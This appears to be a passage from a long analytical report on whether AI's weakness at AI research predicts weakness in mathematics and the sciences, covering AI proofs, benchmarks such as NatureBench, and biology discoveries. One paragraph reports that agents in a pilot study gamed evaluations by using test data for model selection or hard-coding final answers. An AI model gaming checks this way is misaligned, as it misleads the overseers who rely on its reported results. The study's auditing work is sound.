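Answers are also easy to check in some fields outside pure mathematics. If a proposed solution to a cipher turns a long enough message into readable text, it is almost certainly correct. In the fall of 2026, people used general-purpose AI models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. The news agency AFP (2026) reports in *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* that the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had helped to crack most of the list since mid-September.

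Church's model was available to the public, so these solutions are easier to relate to the AI that ordinary users can use than many of the mathematical results are. They are also a narrower achievement, because reading the letter is one step in a historian's work. The historian still has to decide whether the letter changes what we believe about the war.

AI has found new weaknesses in cryptography that is still in use. Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders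 can't judge how much their staff guided the models. The findings are good evidence that AI can contribute to new research in cryptography, but weak evidence that it can do such research alone.

### How much people helped

The amount of human help varied widely, and the most famous result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, had a lot. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says the proof apparently needed the expertise of its guide, Alpöge, unlike other recent AI results. Alpöge recognized which ideas to combine and where to apply them, which is a large part of what an experienced mathematician contributes to a joint project. The proof is strong evidence that AI can be an outstanding collaborator. Claude's August result is a much smaller advance, but it is better evidence of what AI can do without an expert, because Sumner could not have supplied the mathematics.

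OpenAI's October results also needed little direction, if a single prompt produced almost all of them. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August, gives a similar account of an earlier batch, in which OpenAI's model produced the mathematical arguments and people used the same model to turn them into papers.

AI systems also relied on existing human work. Claude's August result combined recent papers by several number theorists with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called two of OpenAI's October solutions "deeply creative" and recognized one of his own favorite techniques in them. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics, and the model used it on two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be more different.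 Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, pointed out that OpenAI's model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove the unit distance conjecture in May, but he didn't think any human should get credit for that solution.

These results can be human-level even though they rely on earlier work. Human mathematicians also use published methods, and they admire colleagues who apply a known method where nobody had thought to try it.

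The results differ more sharply in cost. OpenAI estimated that the model's output for its ten August results would cost about $2,000 at public prices. In September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that a fluid's motion, under the standard equations, can start out smooth and break down in finite time, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, puts the computing cost at $15 million or more, which would pay 100 mathematicians $150,000 each for a year. Generations of mathematicians had failed to solve the problem, but it would be hard to defend a claim that AI matched human researchers on it at similar cost.

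The human contribution to that solution is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem with Alpöge, and his account of their role differs substantially from OpenAI's. Both sides agree that the solution builds on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

### Solving problems and posing them

Buzzard objects that knowing what to ask matters more than finding the answer. In July he told Fortune that people had tried to get machines to pose questions, but the machines were "abysmal" at it because the questions they produced were all boring, obviously true or obviously false. He pointed out that the great problems are named after the people who posed them.

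Mathematicians nevertheless count solving someone else's problem as research of the highest order. Grigori Perelman became famous for proving the original Poincaré conjecture, about three-dimensional spaces, nearly a century after Henri Poincaré posed it. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes one reaction to OpenAI's October release: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal." If a person's solution to a set problem counts as research, an AI's solution to the same problem should too.

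Who chose the problems, and how, matters more. AI could look better than it is if its developers reported only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis rules this out, because people had for decades named it as the result to watch for. This is a good argument about AI working with an expert, but a weaker one about AI working alone, because Alpöge guided the proof.

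Lists of open problems are also an unusual basis for comparing AI with people, because they leave out every problem that people have solved. An AI could solve hundreds of open problems and still fail at some proofs that a good mathematician would find in a week. The October results are varied enough that AI's strength probably isn't confined to a few unusual areas of mathematics, but they don't measure how AI would do on the problems a typical mathematician works on.

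AI can partly make up for poor judgment about which problems to try by trying many of them. A mathematician may spend years on one problem, so has to choose carefully. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it solved or made progress on 9% of them. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 per result with the failures included. At such prices, nobody needs to know in advance which problems will yield results. But someone still has to supply 4,000 problems worth solving, and mathematicians had spent generations producing these.

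There is some evidence that AI can do part of this work too. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, but it noticed that the attempt had produced something else of value and offered to write it up as a paper. The agents in the open-ended tests of AI research mostly failed to notice what their failed attempts were good for. Claude did not pose a new question, though, because number theorists had long wanted to improve that bound. The agents in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* did pose their own problems, but their quality is uncertain. Neither case refutes Buzzard's claim, though it dates from July and models have improved a lot since then.

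### Proofs without explanations

Mathematicians usually want a proof to show why a theorem is true. Mathew accepted that the Jacobian counterexample was correct, but added that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". For Buzzard, understanding a result means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could reconstruct it from the central idea.

By this standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has so far given mathematicians very little. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, which passed 250,000 pages and which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

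Terence Tao of UCLA said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Tao is right, the 17 million lines contain valuable ideas that someone still has to extract. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects this to take years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes of OpenAI's October results that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He adds that people could also leave both understanding and applying the ideas to AI.

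Other AI proofs are much easier to follow. The main step of Claude's August proof is a single inequality, and Anthropic's mathematicians condensed the proof into a short note for experts. OpenAI lists five papers in which mathematicians built on its May disproof of the unit distance conjecture, including one that disproves the well-known sum-product conjecture for real numbers. AI proofs can therefore give people usable ideas, even if the most famous one hasn't yet.

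A proof can also count as human-level research without explaining much. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, that four colors are enough for any flat map, by having a computer check very many cases. Many mathematicians found the proof unsatisfying but accepted it as a major result. A proof that explains little is less valuable, but that doesn't mean its author is worse at proving theorems.

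Mathematicians also have to explain their proofs, which is a separate ability. David Holmes, a coauthor of a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine that authorship combines many roles, such as having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for it and answering questions about it. He argues that a language model can't fill all of them. Some of these roles depend more on social standing than on ability, since a model has no reputation to lose. But a model that couldn't answer colleagues' questions about its own proof would lack an ability that mathematicians expect of one another.

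AI has also passed a limit that Buzzard described in July. He said that it could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to cover gaps with plausible filler. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September was 166 pages long, and its model verified the answer in Lean.

### Where the argument fails and where it survives

Aaronson wrote in September that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Proving theorems is one part of a researcher's work, so comparing his judgment with AI's failure at a different part of AI research would be a mistake. The table compares the two fields on the same kind of work.

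| What AI has to do as well as people | Mathematics | AI research | The argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a set problem, with little direction | It does so for many open problems | It beat experts at choosing experiments, but failed to match a published training method | Refuted |
| Carry out an open-ended project | No comparable test | It failed in two case studies | Not refuted |
| Do a researcher's whole job | Not shown | Not shown | Not refuted |

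The argument's conclusion is false for problems that AI is given to solve. AI has solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, sometimes without expert guidance. For small AI research tasks with a score, the shortfall premise is the false one, because the best model beat the experts in TasteVal. For important discoveries, the ordering premise is more likely to be the false one.

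The closest comparison involves nearly the same model in mathematics and AI research. OpenAI's ten August results, on mathematical problems nobody had solved, came from an internal version of Astra. When Epoch AI later tested the released GPT-6 Astra in InnovationEval, the model couldn't match a published training method that it had probably read about.

However, a single failure is weak evidence. OpenAI's model made no progress on about 91% of the problems in its October attempt, so a model equally good at AI research could easily fail on one task. But OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results in one day, while METR found no comparable breakthroughs by AI alone in model training at Anthropic. Chance is a less plausible explanation for that, because Anthropic has strong reasons to have its models try many ideas.

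The agents that failed in the shadow evaluations were working on open-ended projects, so they had to decide what would count as an answer. A stated conjecture settles this in advance. A comparable test in mathematics would give an agent the general question behind an unpublished paper, without its theorems, and have the paper's authors judge what the agent wrote. If an agent could find and prove theorems worth publishing under these conditions, but still failed at similar projects in AI research, that would refute the argument for open-ended work too. Claude's August result suggests that such a test is worth running now.

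## Laboratory and data-driven sciences

The conclusion that AI falls short at other research is harder to refute in the empirical sciences than in mathematics. AI has produced results in biology that specialists would be glad to have found, but nobody has shown it doing the whole job of a biologist, chemist or physicist. Weakness at AI research is only part of the reason, because even an AI that excelled at AI research would still face experiments that take weeks and techniques that nobody has written down.

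### Matching published papers

The broadest test, *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), covers the part of science done on a computer. It turns 90 papers from Nature-family journals, such as *Nature Methods*, into tasks for AI agents. The team started with about 5,500 articles and kept those with a machine-learning problem, public data and a result that a program can score. The agent receives the problem and the data but not the paper's method. It has four hours, no web search and, on most tasks, a single consumer graphics card.

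The tasks use 81 different measures of success, so Wang and colleagues put them on a common scale:

relative gap = (agent's score − published score) / |published score|

They reverse the gap's sign when a lower score is better. An agent matches the paper if the gap is zero or more, and surpasses it if the gap is above 0.1. If the published accuracy is 0.80, an agent that reaches 0.84 has a gap of 0.05, so it matches the paper but doesn't surpass it. Surpassing a paper is sometimes impossible. If the published accuracy is 0.95, a perfect score gives a gap of only 0.053.

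Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, matching the published result on 47.8% of tasks and surpassing it on 17.8%. Rates varied widely between fields:

| Field | Tasks | Match rate (median of ten agents) | Surpass rate of Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational reasoning | 5 | 60.0% | 0% |
| Protein biology | 16 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Cellular omics (large-scale measurements of molecules in cells) | 31 | 35.5% | 22.6% |
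| Physical modeling | 13 | 26.9% | 30.8% |
| Molecular design | 11 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Biomedical modeling | 14 | 17.9% | 7.1% |

The ten agents largely found the same fields hard. The rank correlation between each agent's order and the median order ranged from 0.71 to 1.00, where 1 means the same order. A random order of six fields would reach 0.71 about 7% of the time, so one such result would be weak evidence, but ten are unlikely to be chance. The difficulty therefore probably comes from the tasks or from something all these models share, rather than from one company's training choices. The agents are not fully independent evidence, because developers train their models on similar data and the median includes each agent's own results.

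This order is not a ranking of the sciences. The 60% in relational reasoning is three tasks out of five. The order also changes with the standard, since Opus 4.7 surpassed the published result most often in physical modeling and never in relational reasoning. A field may also look hard because its published results were unusually good or took far more computing than the agents had.

Most of the agents' failures resemble their failures in AI research. Wang and colleagues attributed 45.1% of the agents' failures to a poor choice of method and 24.4% to too little time or computing, but only 3.1% to misunderstanding the task. When agents succeeded, they mostly used general machine-learning engineering, such as turning the scientific problem into a standard prediction problem. Reasoning about the science led to a different but effective method in only 8.3% of the successes.

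Claude Opus 4.6 often fell short of published results even when it was given the method. To check the tasks, Wang and colleagues gave it the original papers and told it to reproduce their methods. It beat or came within 5% of the published score on 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the papers, it had fully matched the published score on 33. Some of the original methods may need more than four hours on one graphics card. In that case, the match rates partly reflect the time and hardware limits, and researchers who spent months on a paper would also have failed under them.

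### Improving scientific models

Agents did much better when they started from the best published model. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the paper, code and data for 20 scientific benchmarks in 11 fields. The tasks included forecasting how much carbon forests store, identifying molecules from mass spectra and removing noise from dark-matter search data. Each agent had 12 hours and eight H200 AI chips.

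On every benchmark, at least one of the four agents beat the best published result. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the score by 10.4% on average, and GPT-5.4 in Codex by 4.4%. These results don't contradict *NatureBench*, where the agents had to find a method themselves with far less computing power. They also don't show that the agents were better than people, since no human researcher spent 12 hours with eight H200s trying to improve the same models, and a competent one might well have succeeded.

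The agents also needed close supervision. In a pilot study that used the original code as released, they seriously gamed the evaluation on five of 12 tasks, for example by using test data to choose a model or writing the final answers into the code. Zhong and colleagues then withheld the test data and had a separate agent do the scoring. Auditing agents found no cheating under the new rules.

Most of the improvement came from routine engineering, such as adjusting learning rates or making a model larger. One exception was PFDelta, a benchmark for predicting how electricity flows through a power grid. Opus 4.6 reduced the error by 64% and 65% in the two runs in which it found a non-obvious way to change what the prediction model was trained to minimize, and by 33% and 29% in the other two. When Zhong and colleagues allowed it only to tune existing settings, it reduced the error by less than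 5%.

Zhong and colleagues wrote guidance telling agents to review the literature first, keep every chip busy and ask themselves each hour whether they were just tweaking settings. With this guidance, the average improvement for Opus 4.6 rose to 20.1%. However, the guidance came from studying failures on these same benchmarks, so it may help less elsewhere.

Giving the agents more time helped much less. Zhong and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 and Codex with the new guidance for three days on each of two benchmarks. On the forest carbon benchmark, Opus had earlier improved the score by 35.3% in 12 hours with a model that no longer fed each forecast into the next. Neither agent found this idea in the three-day runs. Opus improved the test score by 8.8%. Codex blended dozens of models that fitted the validation data very well, but its final submission did 25% worse than the original on the test data.

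The other benchmark was a harder version of PFDelta. Opus made most of its progress in the first 12 hours and spent the other 60 tuning learning rates, finishing with an improvement of 88%. Codex did better by using the neural network's prediction as the starting point for Newton–Raphson, a classical method that solves equations by repeated correction. It applied up to four corrections, depending on how far off the prediction was. This removed 99.5% of the error but took about 54 milliseconds per case, compared with 3.3 for Opus's solution.

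The three-day runs suggest that agents can have ideas that draw on the science, but not reliably. Four runs are too few to estimate how often they do. But the agents didn't rediscover the forest carbon idea, which one of them had already found in a sixth of the time, and this suggests that working longer isn't enough to produce insight.

### What these tests can show about science

Both tests are close to AI research applied to scientific data. An agent that chooses poor methods for training a language model will probably also choose poor methods for training a model of proteins, because much of the skill is the same. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that left chips idle and settled early on one approach, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did. Weakness at AI research is a good explanation for the weak results here because the two tasks overlap so much. For the same reason, the results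 are weak evidence about sciences that involve other kinds of work.

The tests leave out most other kinds of research. Wang and colleagues excluded laboratory experiments, pure theory, hardware and any task that needs physical interaction. Zhong and colleagues accepted ten of 497 candidate benchmarks from one major conference. In every task that remained, a scientist had already chosen the question, collected the data and decided which number would measure success. A biologist may get a better prediction score without learning why a protein misfolds.

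The automatic scores also give agents quick feedback, which most scientists lack. Agents could therefore do worse in ordinary scientific work than in these tests. They could also do better at tasks that have little to do with machine learning. The results can't show which is more likely. The models tested, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, are also no longer the best available.

### Judging what will work

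Scientists have to judge which projects are likely to succeed before they run them. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability using 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They asked six models, the newest being GPT-5.4, whether particular advances would happen by a given date. Average accuracy ranged from 46.4% in materials science to 51.6% in medicine, with AI research in between. Random guessing would have given 50%, and always answering "no" would have given 57%.

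The models judged feasibility about equally badly in every field, which supports the idea of a common weakness if these questions measure research taste. But they may measure something else. One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that drugs with an unusual effect on an opioid receptor strengthen pain relief in mice without worsening certain side effects. GPT-5.4 answered "no", reasoning that such an exact finding was unlikely to appear by then. It was wrong, but its reasoning was sensible, because most findings that anyone could describe in such detail will not appear by a given date.

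GPT-5.4's accuracy was about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, many of which it could have read about, and 49% on later ones. Poor foresight can't explain the low accuracy on the earlier advances. The questions may instead test whether a model can tell a real finding from a slightly altered version of it.

People answered 73.0% of questions correctly on a sample of 100 advances in AI, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, which had the same information. So the questions can be answered. However, GPT-4o was already an old model, and some participants may have partly remembered the answers, although Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognized.

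The models were much better at picking out the approach that had worked. Given four options, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79.2% of the time. The six models' average accuracy was 63.5% in biology and 53.4% in AI. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the ordering premise, though the AI questions may just have been harder.

### An enzyme system in virus DNA

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had discovered a new enzyme system. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the discovery to that of CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that biologists first noticed as an unusual repeated pattern in DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

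Anthropic's scientists chose to study reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. AI agents surveyed the DNA around these enzymes across 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins, as Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). They found 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

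One of the top candidates was a family of enzymes from jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Next to the enzyme's gene were a partner gene and a long row of similar DNA units, each about 200 letters long. Ordinary search software looks for features that users specify in advance, so it can miss unexpected patterns. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA itself. In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) likens this to spotting them by eye. Yoon and colleagues also traced Claude's detection of the repeats to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA.

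Noticing an anomaly and seeing that it deserves attention is an important part of research, but people can't do it for billions of sequences. Yoon and colleagues point out that even systematic surveys usually end with experts inspecting the results by hand, which limits how much data anyone can examine. At this one step, the agents appear to have done as well as a specialist would, on far more data than specialists could read.

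The discovery is incomplete because nobody knows what the system does. Laboratory data show that viruses infecting *Staphylococcus* bacteria make a lot of RNA from the repeats, in separate units, which suggests that the different RNAs direct the enzyme. Finding out what the enzyme does with them will take more experiments. Biologists reported the first CRISPR repeats in 1987 but did not show experimentally until 2007 that they were part of an immune system.

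The finding may also not have been new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told reporters that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team, which had shared that work with Claude. Anthropic responded that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them, according to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Hunt reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

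Who was first matters little in judging whether the agents' result is human-level. If they found the system independently, they matched a team of specialists, and the overlap suggests that specialists considered the system worth studying. If the Copenhagen work influenced the search, the result is much weaker evidence of what AI can find.

The amount of guidance matters more. Anthropic says its scientists gave "only high-level direction", but it also says in the same announcement that agents and people worked together "in every step of the process". The session transcripts are good evidence that Claude noticed the repeats, but weaker evidence about how much people's earlier choices, such as the enzyme family and the design of the search, made the discovery likely. The safest conclusion is that AI, under direction, has matched specialists at one step of biological research.

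### Designing proteins that work in a laboratory

A better test of AI in laboratory science is whether its designs work when someone makes them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes an attempt to design small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Protein engineers have typically needed months per target. Anthropic gave the job to Claude Opus 4.8 and a preview of Mythos, and says it then left them to work on their own. The models chose where on each target to bind, ran existing design software and screened the candidates. Laboratory tests confirmed that some of the designs worked, and Anthropic says some beat designs by human experts.

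The models had a lot of help. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that they had roughly 16,000 words of instructions and used established tools such as RFdiffusion, which generates protein structures. They could also use up to 12,500 hours of H100 computing in a 48-hour session, equivalent to about 260 chips running nonstop. Human protein engineers use the same software, so using it doesn't disqualify the result. The instructions matter more, because they supplied much of the procedure an engineer would have to know or work out.

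Opus 4.8 contributed to protein designs that worked, even though reviewers in the shadow evaluations rejected its two papers from open-ended AI research. But the two tasks are very different. In protein design, people had chosen the target and written the procedure, and a laboratory measurement showed whether a design had succeeded. The result is evidence against the argument as it applies to set problems in biology, but not as it applies to open-ended projects.

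Anthropic also tested Claude on chemical analysis. eWeek reports that, given raw instrument files from a contract laboratory and a short prompt, Claude worked out the undocumented file format and estimated that a compound was 96.4% pure. The laboratory's own figure was 96.33%. This skill is useful, but laboratories do this kind of analysis every day, and someone else had run the experiment.

### Physical limits

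Experiments outside a computer are often slow. In its three-day run on the power grid benchmark, Codex launched about 1,226 experiments. A biologist who ran one experiment a week would need more than 23 years to run that many. Laboratories run many experiments in parallel, but when the design of one depends on the result of another, they have to run them in sequence. If experiments take up 80% of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, the project finishes only 1.25 times as fast (1/0.8).

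Many techniques are also hard to learn from text. A written protocol may include an instruction to mix a sample gently, but an experienced scientist knows how gently and can tell from the sample's appearance when something has gone wrong. An agent that has read every published protocol may still lack this knowledge. It may also struggle to tell whether an experiment failed because the idea was wrong or because somebody handled the sample badly. AI researchers face a similar problem with bugs, but they can usually rerun the same code.

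Robots are good at procedures that laboratories repeat thousands of times, such as moving small amounts of liquid between plates. Much laboratory work is less regular. For example, a plant biologist may add fresh coconut water to help cells recover after their walls have been removed, even though nobody knows all the ingredients responsible. If setting up a robot for a procedure takes 200 hours and saves one hour per run, it is worthwhile for a test that a laboratory will run 10,000 times but not for one that a student will run five times. Many rarely repeated procedures may still be done by hand until robots can do skilled manual work in general.

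Other obstacles are easier to remove. Anthropic's *agents in biology* describes biological data that follows unstated conventions and that people access by clicking through web pages. Software packages such as Biopython already let programs access some of this data directly. If an agent fails because it can't download a dataset, that failure isn't evidence that it is bad at biology.

None of these limits depends on how good AI is at AI research. Better AI research might eventually produce better robots, but it would not make cells grow faster. So AI can fall short in both AI research and a laboratory science for different reasons.

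The limits matter less if AI has human help. The head of a laboratory may rarely do experiments in person and still be a good scientist. A fair comparison would give the AI skilled technicians too. If it then chose bad experiments or misread their results, the likely cause would be poor judgment, which could also explain its failures in open-ended AI research.

Physical limits already make it unlikely that AI could do a laboratory scientist's whole job without human hands. Suppose they leave a 5% chance that AI is human-level at that job, and that q, the chance that AI falls short at AI research if it is human-level in the other field, is 0.5. By the same calculation as before, learning that AI falls short at AI research lowers the 5% to 2.7%. The argument's conclusion is probably true, but people who reject the ordering premise would have expected AI to fall short at this job anyway.

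## How far ability in one field predicts ability in another

In many fields of research, nobody has properly compared AI with human researchers, so predictions of how good AI is in those fields have to be based on fields where such comparisons exist, including AI research. The evidence suggests that these predictions are fairly reliable about which of two models is better. They are much less reliable about whether either model is as good as a person, and the argument depends on that comparison.

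### Three meanings of "transfer"

When people say that AI's ability transfers between fields, they may mean any of three things:

- Correlation: models that do better than other models in one field also tend to do better in another.
- Training transfer: training or experience in one field makes a model better at another.
- Shared shortfall: a model that is below human level in one field is also below human level in another.

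The argument depends on a shared shortfall, but most of the published evidence is about correlation. A small example shows why even a perfect correlation isn't enough. Suppose five models get these scores:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E | Human standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

A model's score in AI research predicts its score in mathematics exactly. Yet Model E, the best of the five, is above the human standard in mathematics but below it in AI research, and Model D also meets the standard only in mathematics. Every model that is human-level in mathematics therefore falls short at AI research, so q, the chance of such a shortfall in the earlier Bayesian calculation, is 100% for these models. If the human standards were swapped, to 4 in AI research and 6 in mathematics, the correlation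 would still be perfect but the ordering premise would hold.

A correlation between fields can help predict whether a model will match human experts once someone knows how those experts score. If good mathematicians score 4 in mathematics, a new model's score in AI research predicts whether it will match them. Even without testing the new model in mathematics, someone must test mathematicians and earlier models on the same mathematics problems to find the human standard and the correlation.

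If training a model in AI research also improves its mathematics, that doesn't show that a model that falls short in one field will fall short in the other. The training might raise its mathematics score by two points, but whether the model then reaches human level depends on its starting score and the human standard.

### A general factor in test scores

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

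Correlations like these are the reason for summarizing each model's ability in one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, finds that a single number predicts most benchmark scores well. It also notes that a single number can't show when one model is better at coding and another is better at understanding images.

Researchers have tried to measure how much of the variation in models' benchmark scores a single number can capture. Principal component analysis combines the scores into weighted sums, called components, the first of which captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variation. Factor analysis, a related method, estimates hidden quantities that would explain why scores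 rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation.

These percentages depend heavily on which benchmarks and models the researchers include. They also partly reflect the passage of time, because newer models are better at almost everything as developers improve their data, methods and computing power together. Reading and arithmetic scores would likewise be strongly correlated among children aged 5 to 15, even if practicing one did nothing for the other. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models from many years will tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

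Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove the effect of time. Zhu used scores on 12 benchmarks from the same leaderboard as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, so the two analyses are not independent. Across the 96 model configurations with complete scores, the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. After Zhu adjusted every score for the model's release date, that share fell to 59.6%. But the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a rise of 5.3 percentage points to a fall of 32.7, so it is unclear how much of this general factor reflects progress over time.

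Zhu also tested how well a model's other scores predict its score on a benchmark left out of the calculation. For four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Models therefore seem to have specialized strengths, but these add little to the prediction. This small gain disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

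Models may have become more specialized since developers began training them to reason at length. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared models' scores on four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward. The later sample is too small to confirm a change.

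None of this shows where people would rank. In the example of the five models, a single factor explains *all* of the variation between models, yet the shared shortfall is still absent. The argument depends on how hard each field is for AI compared with how hard it is for people. Correlations between models can't reveal this, because a field being unusually easy for every model doesn't change their order. In *NatureBench*, largely the same fields were hard for each agent, which suggests that such differences exist.

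### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI's post suggests two reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and it is the only thing developers can improve. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. AI's history has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else, whereas early language models, after general training on web text, outperformed specialized systems at many language tasks.

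In the deep world, a shortfall at AI research is therefore more informative about other fields. In the contingent world, it may only mean that developers haven't yet found good data or training methods for AI research, and they could already have succeeded in mathematics.

Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent view in the second component of its analysis. It separated models that were good at agentic tasks from models that were good at vision and mathematics, and the models at the agentic end were nearly all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and at the time this hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI considered it weak evidence. Epoch AI thought developers' heavy spending on specialized training data might be stronger evidence, since they would need less of it if training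 in one area improved everything. But developers might also buy the data because even small gains in a valuable product are worth the cost.

Claude had been weak in mathematics, but by August 2026 a research version of it had substantially improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis. This fits both the view that ability is general and the view that it is specific to each field, because Anthropic may have improved the model's general ability, trained it more on mathematics, or both.

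### Predicting mathematics from coding

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) provides a more direct test of whether evidence from one field predicts ability in another. A benchmark is saturated when the best models answer nearly every question correctly, so their scores no longer distinguish them. The researchers asked whether *how* models solved the easy questions could predict how well they would do on harder ones. They used benchmarks in coding, cybersecurity, mathematics and science, and made their predictions as follows:

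1. They took models from one half-year as references and tried to predict the ability of models released in the next.
2. They classed a question as easy if the three best reference models all answered it correctly. Each model's results on the remaining questions gave its true ability.
3. They showed a language model two correct solutions to the same easy question, by different models, and asked which came from the more capable one. The solutions included the models' reasoning and use of tools.
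4. They used comparisons between reference models to learn how the judge's choices related to real differences in ability. They could then convert its choices about a new model into a predicted ability.

To predict across fields, they used solutions from one field in step 3 and true abilities from another in step 4. The table shows the average squared error for 16 new models. The baseline predicts the reference models' average ability for every new model, without using the solutions.

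| Field predicted | From its own solutions | From coding or security solutions | From mathematics solutions | From science solutions | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.14 | 0.35 (security) | 2.52 | 1.59 | 2.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.26 | 0.33 (coding) | 1.16 | 0.94 | 1.39 |
| Mathematics | 0.42 | 0.08 to 0.31 | – | – | 1.32 |
| Science | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.31 | – | – | 0.65 |

Coding and security solutions predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as those fields' own solutions did. But mathematics and science solutions did not predict coding ability significantly better than the baseline. Their errors were 18 and 11 times as large, respectively, as those from coding solutions.

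This asymmetry could come from the subject of the coding tasks or from their format. If the subject explains it, the asymmetry gives the argument some support, because coding is the closest of the four fields to AI research, and a model's failures in AI research might also help predict how good it is at mathematics. But the format may be the reason. In the coding and security tasks, agents worked through many steps with tools, whereas the mathematics and science tasks were mostly single questions. A long record of an agent looking for a bug may reveal more about general ability than a short answer to an exam question. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations without comparing both kinds of task within one field.

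The tests also consisted of benchmark questions, such as contest problems in mathematics and existing software bugs. They are only indirect evidence about research because they did not require choosing a question or deciding what would count as an answer. They also predicted a model's ability only relative to other models, with no human standard.

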